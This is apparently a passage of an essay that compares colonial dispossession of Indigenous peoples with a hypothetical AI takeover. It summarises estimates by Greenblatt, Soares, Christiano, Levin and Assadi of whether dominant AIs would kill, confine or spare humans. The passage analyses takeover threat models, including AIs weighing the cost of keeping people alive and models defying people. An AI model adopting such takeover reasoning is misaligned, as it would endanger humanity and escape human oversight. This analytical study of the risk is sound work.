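Assadi thinks conquerors have seldom taken everything, and those who did were usually acting against their own interests. He prefers Jefferson's policy of teaching tribes to farm so that they would need less land, and says it worked well for the Cherokee. Assadi says Jackson abandoned it out of racism and because the government had too few police to keep whites out. By expelling the Cherokee, Jackson taught tribes farther west to distrust American promises and made later wars worse.

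Assadi is right that removal could be very expensive, as the Seminole war showed. But Jefferson's policy of encouraging Native people to farm so that they would sell land had already failed, since the Cherokee took up farming and then refused to sell.

There is also little sign that expelling the Cherokee made it harder to buy land from other tribes. The government went on buying large tracts cheaply in Minnesota and the Pacific Northwest in the 1850s. When war came to the plains in the 1860s, the tribes there had newer grievances, including Sand Creek and the forts on the Bozeman Trail. Removal may have left the country as a whole worse off, but it was rational for the Georgians who demanded it, because they got the Cherokee farms and gold fields while federal taxpayers paid for the soldiers.

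Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a conqueror rationally taking everything. He argues that the difference in technology was enormous and that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. He is largely right about the technology but wrong about negotiation, since Robinson did negotiate with the last bands fighting in the east. The colonists got the whole island, but only after a war in which they suffered heavy losses. An early treaty of the kind Governor Arthur later wished for might have got them most of the land with smaller losses.

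In the AXRP interview, Assadi adds that the Tasmanians did not start out in the same property system as the Europeans, whereas humans and AIs would. The Herero of German South West Africa are a better test, because they already traded with Germans on credit, yet the government still confiscated all their land. Assadi could fairly call this irrational, since the war and its aftermath damaged the colony's own economy. In that case, though, human safety would depend on AIs having better judgment than the German generals had.

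In the interview, Assadi estimated that humans would still face a 5 to 10 percent chance of extinction or enslavement if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

### The price of leaving people alive

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives people better odds of surviving a takeover than Soares does, because the AIs would give up so little by sparing them. Greenblatt expects dominant AIs to build industry on a scale that could boil the oceans. If they did not care about people at all, and nobody else gave them a reason to keep people alive, everyone would die as a side effect. But keeping people alive would probably delay the building by less than a month. AIs planning to spread across the universe would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach because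 of that delay.

A very slight wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have one. They might care a little themselves, or expect a reward from some other powerful party, such as an alien civilization. He sees a 20 percent chance that such a weak motive would fail. The AIs might be impatient, or in a race with each other where any delay would put them at a serious disadvantage. They might also never act on the motive, since organizations are bad at pursuing very small aims.

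Greenblatt estimates about a 25 percent chance of human extinction if AIs take over, and expects that about half of all people would die. Most of the extinction risk, 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion. The violence of the takeover adds about 5 points, and AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition add about 4.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had made a similar case in a comment on Soares's post. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on protecting nature, and even on honoring gods most of their members do not believe in. Christiano thought an AI was more likely to kill people while fighting other AIs, or because it was too weak to be sure of winning otherwise.

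Soares thinks that making an AI care even a little about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI might well end up caring about something resembling humans, but it would then probably build whatever best satisfied that preference, which would not be humans. Soares made the same point in reply to Greenblatt, and welcomed their agreement that a takeover would at best leave people living like zoo animals. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is an enormous amount of matter, and an AI that only slightly preferred living people to an empty Earth might prefer that matter to both.

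Settler governments did not always keep Indigenous people alive, even when doing so would have cost little. Hundreds of Blackfeet starved in the winter of 1883–84 because officials were slow, though no one had decided to kill them. This is close to Greenblatt's worry about very small aims. But sparing humans would take a far smaller share of the AIs' resources, and a better-organized mind might not be so careless.

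An AI that spared humans because doing so took few resources might still confine them to a much smaller space than any American reservation. The Redwood Research post notes that AIs with only a slight concern for people might destroy the natural world and keep the survivors in a shelter, because saving the Earth would take more resources than saving its inhabitants.

John Clark Levin thinks Greenblatt is too optimistic, and puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 percent of humanity. He argues that people who saw the oceans were about to boil would fight, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He thinks it unlikely that about half of humanity would die, and compares takeovers to fatal airliner crashes, most of which kill either a few of the passengers or all of them. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh the downsides of its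 actions, because current models that defy people often seem to have lapsed into delusion or malice.

Colonial wars often ended partway between sparing a people and exterminating them. In Tasmania, California and South West Africa, most of the Indigenous people died, but the killing stopped or slowed while some were still alive, usually once the survivors were too weak to be dangerous. Modern humans might not become harmless so easily. As Soares points out, people who had built one superintelligent AI could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. The Lakota's strength won them a treaty because the government could end the danger by giving up a road. Humans would be in a worse position than the Lakota if the AI could end the danger only by killing them.

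### Where the comparison breaks

Settlers and Indigenous peoples belonged to the same species. They could learn each other's languages, marry and have children together, and missionaries could believe they were saving souls like their own. A dominant AI would have no such ties unless its training had given it something similar.

Belonging to the same species also made the conflict worse, because settlers and Indigenous peoples needed the same well-watered land. An AI might prefer deserts or asteroids, at least at first. But settlers had to keep the land habitable for themselves, while an AI might have no use for breathable air. Colonial employers also had to wait years for a child to become a worker, whereas an AI could copy itself as fast as it could get computers.

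Settlers also answered to people far away. Arthur feared a rebuke from London, and Bülow could warn the Kaiser about Germany's standing abroad. When soldiers reported the massacre at Sand Creek, eastern voters and members of Congress could investigate it. By definition, no human public could overrule a dominant AI. A group of AIs might restrain its own members, but people would then depend on the conscience or self-interest of other AIs.

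Rival powers also gave some Indigenous peoples protection. Knox wanted to keep the Creeks friendly partly because Spain and Britain were close by, and some Herero survived by reaching British territory. Thompson's competing AIs could protect humans in similar ways, provided they did not agree to divide humans up among themselves. Greenblatt's aliens could do so only if they exist and care how the AI treats humans.

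Indigenous peoples had no say in what kind of people the settlers would be. Humans have an advantage here, because developers choose how to train an AI before it has any power over people. Soares argued that horses survived after they stopped being useful because some people like having them around. An AI that felt that way about humans would not kill them, in his account, but he did not think anyone knew how to build one.
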